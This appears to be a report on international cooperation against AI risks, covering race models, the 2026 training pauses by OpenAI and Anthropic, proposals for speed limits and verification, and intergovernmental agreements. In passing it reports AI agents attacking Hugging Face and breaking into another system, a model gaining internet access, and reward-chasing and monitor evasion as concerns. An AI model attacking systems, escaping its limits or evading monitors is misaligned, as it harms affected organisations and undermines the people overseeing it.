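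| Screening DNA orders | Makes its own suppliers harder to misuse | Screening by suppliers in other countries |
| Adopting new encryption | Protects information within its own systems | The same change by the people it communicates with |
| Restricting open-weight models | Limits releases by its own companies | Similar limits in every country that can build such models |

Restrictions on open-weight models depend most on other countries' cooperation, since a single foreign release can make them ineffective. Screening by suppliers also depends heavily on it, although each supplier that joins leaves an attacker with fewer choices. By contrast, a hospital that installs its software updates is safer whatever other hospitals do.

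Britain is investing in national defences against both cyber and biological threats. It plans to spend £60 million on the first phase of an automated cyber-defence system and £70 million on a centre that will look for weaknesses in essential services. It has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Many countries couldn't afford such programmes, but they could benefit from a vaccine or software fix from one.

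Even the best health service needs information from abroad. If infections double every five days and a foreign government hides an outbreak for 20 days, the outbreak will be 16 times as large by the time other countries hear of it. Closing the borders may then only delay the disease's arrival.

Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness because they would help against both deliberate and natural pandemics. Bengio and colleagues also mention better ways to stop germs from spreading indoors. Cleaner air in schools and hospitals, for instance, would protect people from a new disease before anyone had identified it, and would also reduce ordinary infections such as flu.

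## Why might states fail to prevent a danger they all share?

A government that pays for cleaner air in its schools mainly protects its own people. If a government makes its AI developers slow down, people everywhere become a little safer, but its own companies may lose customers to foreign rivals. Each government may therefore wait for the others, and all of them may end up in more danger than any of them wanted. This is a collective-action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest bring about a result they all like less than one they could have reached together.

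### A game with two states

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rival states can each develop AI carefully or fast. If only one goes fast, it gains 8 and its rival loses 8. If both go fast, these effects cancel out. But each state that goes fast also adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 100, which is an average loss of 5 for each.

If only one state goes fast, it gets 8 − 5 = 3, while its rival gets −8 − 5 = −13. If both go fast, the chance of disaster is 10% and each gets −10. The table gives one state's result for each combination of choices.

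| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 0 | −13 |
| State goes fast | 3 | −10 |

A state does better by 3 if it goes fast, whatever its rival does. Both states can work this out, so both go fast and each gets −10, although each would have got 0 if both had been careful. Neither wants a disaster or misjudges the danger. Each counts the 5 it adds to its own losses but ignores the 13 its rival loses as a result.

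Suppose instead that each fast state adds a 10% chance of disaster. A state that goes fast alone gets 8 − 10 = −2, and its careful rival gets −18. If both go fast, each gets −20. Being careful is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so both states are careful without a treaty. Being careful becomes the better choice once the added chance of disaster exceeds 8%, because the average loss a state causes itself is then larger than its gain from getting ahead.

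| Chance of disaster each fast state adds | What states do without an agreement | Result for each state | What each would gain from an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Go fast | −2 | 2 |
| 5% | Go fast | −10 | 10 |
| 7% | Go fast | −14 | 14 |
| 10% | Stay careful | 0 | 0 |

Agreement therefore matters most when the danger is serious but not bad enough to make each state stop for its own sake.

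Disagreement about the size of the danger also matters. Suppose one state believes that each state going fast adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, while its rival believes the figure is 5. The worried state is careful but still expects to lose 18, because its rival goes fast in the hope of gaining 3. The worried state would gain by paying its rival anything less than 18 to stop, and the rival should accept anything above 3. Evidence might work as well as money, since the rival would slow down without payment if research convinced it that the true figure was above 8.

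People disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe from AI is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites one group's estimate of a 75% chance if companies develop AI at full speed, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The questions behind these figures differ, but not by enough to explain the whole disagreement.

The game assumes that each state chooses only once. Real rivals can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that do this, and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest the companies can advance their technology. If the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk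 a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The outcome depends on how often such disasters happen (λ), how strongly a company's profit grows with its own progress (α), how strongly it shrinks with its rival's (β), and a parameter g that rises when safety research speeds up. In the simplest version, where λ is constant, both companies race if λ is below (1−g)(α−β), and racing is no longer stable if λ is above (1−g)α. Between these values, either racing or restraint can last. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both companies race when λ is 0.45. If faster safety research raises g to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same λ is enough to stop them from racing.

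When the danger is moderate, each company will hold back if it expects the other to, and both would prefer that to racing. Trust and good information could then be enough to prevent a race, without any outside penalty. When the danger is low, both companies prefer to race, but they consider only their own profits. A disaster that ended those profits might also kill people who were never customers of either company, so a government would have reasons to intervene that the companies lack.

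### How efforts combine

Protection from a disaster is a public good, because nobody can keep others from benefiting. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that efforts to supply a public good can combine in different ways. Scott Barrett applied this to global problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

Suppose three countries put efforts of 2, 5 and 8 into preventing a shared danger. If protection depends on the sum, as with cuts in greenhouse gases, the world gets 15. If it depends on the weakest effort, as when the sea floods an island where its dyke is lowest, the world gets 2. If it depends on the best single effort, as when one country that can deflect an asteroid protects everybody, the world gets 8. If the middle country raised its effort from 5 to 6, protection would increase only in the first case.

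Pandemic safeguards depend largely on the weakest effort, because a single DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders can endanger every country. A rich country with good screening may therefore protect its people better by paying for screening abroad than by adding a second check on its own suppliers. Vaccines are an exception, since one successful laboratory can supply the formula to everyone.

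Preventing loss of control depends on something closer to the sum of all developers' efforts than to the weakest effort alone, though the least careful developers count most. A single system that nobody could stop might be enough for a catastrophe, but strict rules for eight of the 12 developers in the earlier example still removed more than half of the danger. Each developer has a strong temptation to leave the work to others, because its own restraint lowers the total danger only a little and most of the benefit goes to other people, as in the two-state game.

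*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious one may decide for everybody. This problem is known as the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers separately judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead.

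The success of safety research depends mostly on the best single effort. If one laboratory found a reliable way to tell when a model was deceiving its users, every developer could use the method. A large country might gain enough from such a discovery to pay for all the research. But the laboratory would have to publish its method, and other developers would have to bear the cost of using it. OpenAI's new safety monitoring, for instance, adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A developer in a close race might decide not to use such a method.

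### More rivals and more information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build an AI that would transform the world. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would be safe. Safety slows a developer down, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every developer gets nothing.

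*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes three versions of the model, in which developers know everyone's capability, only their own, or not even their own. When they know everyone's, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which its closest rival won't try to overtake it. Here s is that level of safety, Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and e is the rival's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing to the leader, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

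Suppose the leader's AI has a chance s of being safe, its lead is Δ, and the enmity between it and its rival is e. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe victory. A safe victory is worth 1 to the rival, while defeat is worth 1 − e if the leader's AI is safe. The rival will therefore accept defeat only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s can't be higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. If enmity were 0.5, for example because the winner had promised to share its profits, the chance would rise to 60%.

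More developers make the race more dangerous, because the nearest rival is likely to be closer behind the leader. In a model where capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two developers and 83% with five.

Knowledge of the developers' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If the developers didn't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster would be 50% with two developers and 80% with five. A leader who knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but one who knows it is only slightly ahead takes more risks. On average, the extra risks outweigh the extra care.

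In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so only the direction of the change is informative, and even that depends partly on how much danger each new company adds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their behaviour didn't depend only on how willing they were to take risks. An experiment can't reproduce the pressure on the head of a large company, but this one suggests that people may abandon safety to catch up as well as to stay ahead.

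### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own in 2026, which these models do not easily explain. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

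OpenAI also adopted a rule for future alarms, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Under the rule, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. Days before the announcement, it had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it kept to the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until companies had shared standards, as quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.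 That time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's head called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

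Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In the two-state game, a leader who thinks this way puts the gain from going fast well above 8.

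On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, monitoring and similar work. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the delay.

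### How much did restraint cost?

Two weeks, eleven days and six weeks are short in an industry where a lead can last several months. Anthropic's newest products also came out before its delay began. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they didn't regard it as a serious loss.

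Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier decision. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it lost, because they don't know what it would have earned otherwise.

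Short pauses are consistent with the theory. OpenAI paused after its own agents attacked another company and its tests found that a new model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. If its estimate of the danger rose from something like 5% to 10%, caution became its best choice whatever Anthropic did. Once it improved its safeguards, its estimate would fall again and it would have reason to resume. The two-state game predicts pauses that last about as long as the alarm that caused them. It doesn't predict lasting restraint against a danger that a company sees as moderate, and the events of 2026 provide no clear example of such restraint.

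Even a lasting pause by one company might achieve little. In Gan's model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If just one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only partly and the chance would fall to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

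Bengio argues that companies choose to race. The pauses give him some support, since no treaty or law required them. Gan's model also suggests that much of the pressure comes from a commercial prize, which people could change by sharing profits or rewriting market rules. When companies compete for the prize, each demands about 33 times as much extra safety for a month's delay as it would if they decided together. But Gan set the strength of the competition to produce a fast race, so this result is partly built into the model.

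A company can be free to choose and still have poor options. Amodei says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Anthropic to lead so that its good practices spread, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy draws other companies into the race, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company could do so from second place, but thinks its example would be less powerful. If thezvi is right, some of the pressure that companies describe as outside their control comes from their own strategies. States also face pressure to automate to keep up economically, which makes it harder for them to prevent a shared danger.

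### Could companies agree on a limit?

A common rule needs a limit that every developer can measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed one based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models below 0.8 have developed powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects further major abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

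Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models' reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal on 30 November for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models on a capability index where higher scores are better.

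| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure misses progress made after pretraining and that companies use different texts to calculate it.

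A bad limit could add to the danger. If companies could compete only through reinforcement learning, they would do more of it, and Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. OpenAI had met this problem before the attack on Hugging Face. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. A combination is harder to cheat, but rivals would have more to argue about.

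Even companies that want a common limit on speed may need a government's help to agree on one. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from making deals that hurt their customers, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult. Critics fear that rules on speed would protect today's leading companies from newcomers. In September six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

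### Promises that others can check

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. In the two-state game, suppose both states promise to be careful and one secretly goes fast. It gains 3 if its rival doesn't notice. If the rival notices in time and goes fast too, both get −10. The rival would have good reason to go fast, because staying careful would leave it with −13.

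If q is the chance that the rival notices in time, cheating brings an average of 3(1 − q) − 10q, or 3 − 13q. This is below zero only if q is more than 3/13, about 23%. If q is lower, a state that cares only about its own result will break its promise and expect its rival to do the same, so the promise changes nothing. Imperfect verification can therefore deter cheating, as long as it keeps q above 3/13.

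Detection also has to be quick. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, which gives them time to build a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, restraint can last only if this period of secrecy is short enough. When the danger is high enough, restraint can last however long the period is, because racing would be foolish even if nobody noticed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines companies that would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they can't observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

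Anthropic's delay in starting pretraining illustrates the problem. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That legal risk is a reason to believe the delay is real, but it wouldn't let a rival detect cheating in time to respond.

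Evaluators who work inside a company could close much of this gap. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise about speed. An evaluator could see when a training run began, for example. Some promises would still be hard to check. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a new leading model, it won't use the model for research into making future models more capable, but it exempts safety research. An evaluator would have to judge whether a project was research on safety or on capabilities.

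Checking only the largest training runs would not be enough. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. An inspector who looked only for larger runs would have missed most of these models.

Openness can also make a race worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. An agreement could reduce this problem if inspectors saw everything but told other companies only whether a developer had followed the rules. Rivals would then know it was safe to hold back without learning how far ahead or behind they were.

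Even outside evaluation of AI companies would require a lot of trust between rival states. An American company may accept evaluators from an American non-profit, but the Chinese government has little reason to rely on what they report, and the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese evaluators. Inspectors from a country both sides trusted might be more believable. But they would still see secrets worth billions of dollars, some with military uses, and each government would have to believe that none of its secrets would reach the other.

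## What have governments agreed to do together?

Governments have made several agreements about AI, but none lets one country's inspectors into another country's AI companies. Most commit governments only to talk, study or keep one another informed.

| Agreement | What it covers | What governments have to do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Serious harm from frontier AI | Nothing binding | Signed | Signed |
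| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Methods for testing advanced models | Compare methods and run some tests together | Member | Not a member |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Carry out legal duties, once they ratify | Signed | Has not signed |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | All AI outside the military | Discuss the evidence | Opposed the panel | Supports a leading UN role |
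| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Incidents that concern the two countries | Talk to each other | Takes part | Takes part |
| Understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | AI in war | Keep people involved, though nothing is in writing | Takes part | Takes part |

### Bletchley and later summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that many AI risks are international by nature. They were especially concerned about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas of daily life where people already use AI.

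RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* credits the meeting with taking seriously the idea that companies might succeed in building AGI. At the time, the UN, the G20 and other bodies were working on a much wider set of social questions. But the signatories promised only to study shared risks and develop their own policies, so a government could sign without changing anything and face no penalty.

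At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The Paris summit of 2025 had a broader agenda, and about 60 countries signed a statement that paid more attention to AI's effects on work than any other summit statement. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, refused to sign and said it objected to heavy regulation. Britain also refused, saying it wanted more on national security. Neither country cited jobs as a reason.

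### Testing models together

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network.

Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they word the questions differently or give the model different tools. Running tests together can help them find these differences and agree on a method. One joint exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, and countries such as Lesotho need this kind of help.

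The American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network did the same that December. Its members still work on evaluation, but the network can't make a foreign company hand over a model or delay a release. China has frontier developers but is not a member.

### A treaty with legal force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

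A country that ratifies the treaty must make sure that its public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights and democracy, and must give people a way to complain if AI violates their rights. It can apply the same duties to private companies or deal with them by other means.

The convention has the strongest legal duties of these agreements, but it is most useful against harms such as a welfare office's biased software. These are mostly national risks, which countries could often reduce through their own laws. The convention excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a company's internal test.

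### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel reviews evidence but may not tell governments what to do, and neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

The panel has already been useful. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government without its own AI experts could learn what had happened without relying on OpenAI.

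AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's general debate, compared with five four years earlier. Guterres named three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He listed inequality separately from AI, so he was not claiming that unemployment caused by AI threatens humanity.

China has promoted another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It was still a proposal when Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh described it in November 2025. By September 2026, Xinhua reports, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was calling it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and inviting more countries to join.

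### The Security Council meeting

The UN Security Council first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2023. The Indian Express reports that American diplomats spoke there about the danger of AI-assisted censorship and repression, while their Chinese counterparts compared AI that escapes control to a "runaway horse". The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

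France called the meeting. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security.

| Speaker | Dangers the speaker stressed | What the speaker asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, agreements on safe design |
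| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse and loss of control | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways to verify promises, common tests |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Power in too few hands, decisions that people can't understand or control | Common standards, fast incident reports, secure channels for warnings |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Full records of what agents did, more open-source AI |
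| Fu Cong, China | Use by terrorists and criminals, arms races, a wider gap between rich and poor countries | A leading role for the UN |
| Ed Miliband, Britain | AI accidents | Safe systems, open companies, better preparation |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | None that he thought justified global rules | National laws and shared good practice |

The company heads and Bengio largely agreed about the dangers. Governments differed more over who should deal with them. According to Xinhua, Russia's representative, Alexander Lepkin, wanted people to keep control of AI but thought each state should decide how. On that point, Russia was closer to the United States than to China or France. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Miliband said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

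Altman came closest to mentioning economic upheaval. He said AI could resemble either a new Renaissance or "a new Industrial Revolution of upheaval and disarray", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). But he proposed measures on safety standards and incidents, not on wages or taxes.

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the speed of AI development. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States is one of the five, so its opposition is enough to stop the Council from creating a global regulator.

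Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons is narrow enough that every country might accept it. A treaty already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, but it has no inspectors. A new ban would therefore add little unless it also required AI companies to take steps such as testing whether a model helps beginners make a pathogen, or gave other states a way to check that the companies had taken them.

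### What Trump and Xi agreed

Three days after the Security Council meeting, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The agreement followed a three-day summit in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

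Such a channel could prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. Suppose an American company's agent broke into the control system of a Chinese power station during a test. Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered an attack. Through the channel, they could ask, and the Americans could explain and have the agent stopped.

But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and slow to report the Australian break-in. The channel would work much better if both countries required their developers to report incidents quickly.

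In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the US and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Such a protocol would be meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, whereas a channel for incidents helps only after something has gone wrong.

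Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The lack of a text matters because Bessent gave two versions of the promise, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a general could order an operation and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target, which the first version would seem to forbid.

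What counts as involvement is also unclear. An officer is involved whether given an hour to examine a proposed strike or five seconds to approve it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody had defined which decisions humans must make.

An earlier promise was clearer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the affirmation. A nuclear launch is a single, recognisable act, which leaves less room to argue about what the promise means. Neither promise included a way to check that the other side was keeping it.

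### Do the major powers agree on four dangers?

In a July 2026 report, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, argued that the major powers were converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The group compared policies in the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026).

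The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, also covers all four. The American government's main documents match this list less closely.

| Risk | European Union | China | US federal government |
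|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named, and the main subject of a June 2026 order |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Mass manipulation | Named | Named | Officials moved to drop "misinformation" from federal guidance |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Funds research on control, but the president dismisses the warnings |

The American entries on weapons and cyberattacks come partly from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the White House also asked the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, and called for research on how to control AI systems. But in September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI killing everyone were overblown, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

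Even when governments use the same words, they may want different things. For example, China's framework warns that people could use AI to spread false news and interfere in other countries' politics. An American official might see a Chinese law against such content as censorship, which the American delegation warned about at the Security Council in 2023. A treaty against mass manipulation would have to settle whether it covered a government's own propaganda.

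Some of the evidence for convergence doesn't come from governments. GCSP's article, which supports the claim, cites safety frameworks from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute. It also counts a draft bill in the US Congress, though a draft bill isn't binding. These examples show that many experts share the same worries.

American, Chinese and European officials all want someone to check frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. But such testing is voluntary in the United States. The June 2026 order directed federal agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. The EU's rules on the most capable models are compulsory.

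Governments may also agree less than they appear to on which models to test. The Strategic Foresight Group suggests a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 calculations in training, and South Korea and China use reference points near 10^26. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of 10^26, poses a systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would therefore face extra duties in the EU but fall below the proposed international threshold. The group wants countries to review the threshold as methods improve and to consider what a model can do as well as its size.

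The four-risk claim is therefore about right for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where each major power has reason to fear criminals and terrorists, and weakest for mass manipulation. Its inclusion of loss of control has broad support among experts and some governments, but the current American president rejects the more serious warnings.

### Why unemployment is not on the list

ICT4Peace reports that the Strategic Foresight Group chose dangers that are hard to contain within one country, escalate quickly and can cause failures in several sectors at once. Unemployment usually builds up more slowly, and a country's own employers make most of the decisions that cause it. These are reasonable grounds for leaving it out, but mass manipulation doesn't always fit the criteria either, since a politician who uses AI to deceive voters at home may harm nobody abroad.

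The safeguards governments are discussing also suit some dangers better than others. A government that tests a model before release might learn that the model can help someone make a pathogen, but it could not learn how many clerks employers will dismiss, because that depends on prices, wages and how companies reorganise their offices. There is also no single incident to report when thousands of companies each hire slightly fewer people.

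Governments may also have done less together about AI's economic effects because an agreement would probably require countries that profit from AI to give up some revenue. An agreement to keep terrorists from obtaining a new pathogen, by contrast, can help every major power, because all of them would lose if terrorists obtained one. Governments treat unemployment mainly as a domestic matter. The American plan of 2025 proposed studying AI's effects on jobs and retraining American workers, while China's framework warns that AI could change how people view employment and so disturb social order. Both governments have recognised the problem but have not made it a subject for joint action.

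Countries that import most of their AI have more reason to want joint action. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes about African development, argues in the Mail & Guardian article *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* that these countries may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. He wants them to have a formal say in setting the rules, and money to train their regulators.

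Ohemeng-Boamah counts disrupted jobs among the shared dangers, but most of Ohemeng-Boamah's proposals deal with safety, such as reports of serious incidents and common tests for frontier models. None would make up for the tax revenue that importing countries lose when foreign AI replaces their workers, perhaps because financial rules are harder to propose than rules for models.

Fu expressed a similar concern at the Security Council, saying that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He was also defending China's commercial interests, since he objected to pressure on countries to choose American technology over Chinese.

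Countries that import AI can still have influence if they control large markets, public purchasing, minerals or energy. The Strategic Foresight Group calls this "demand-side governance". A group of African governments could, for instance, refuse to buy any model that had not passed an agreed safety test. They might also demand that the seller pay tax where its customers live. This would work best for large groups, because a developer can give up one small market more easily than twenty.

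Latin America has no regional framework for AI. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists political uncertainty, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology companies among the obstacles to regional cooperation, and describes a binding regional agreement as unlikely. The countries that depend most on foreign AI may therefore find it hardest to negotiate the terms on which they use it.

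### Proposals for stronger institutions

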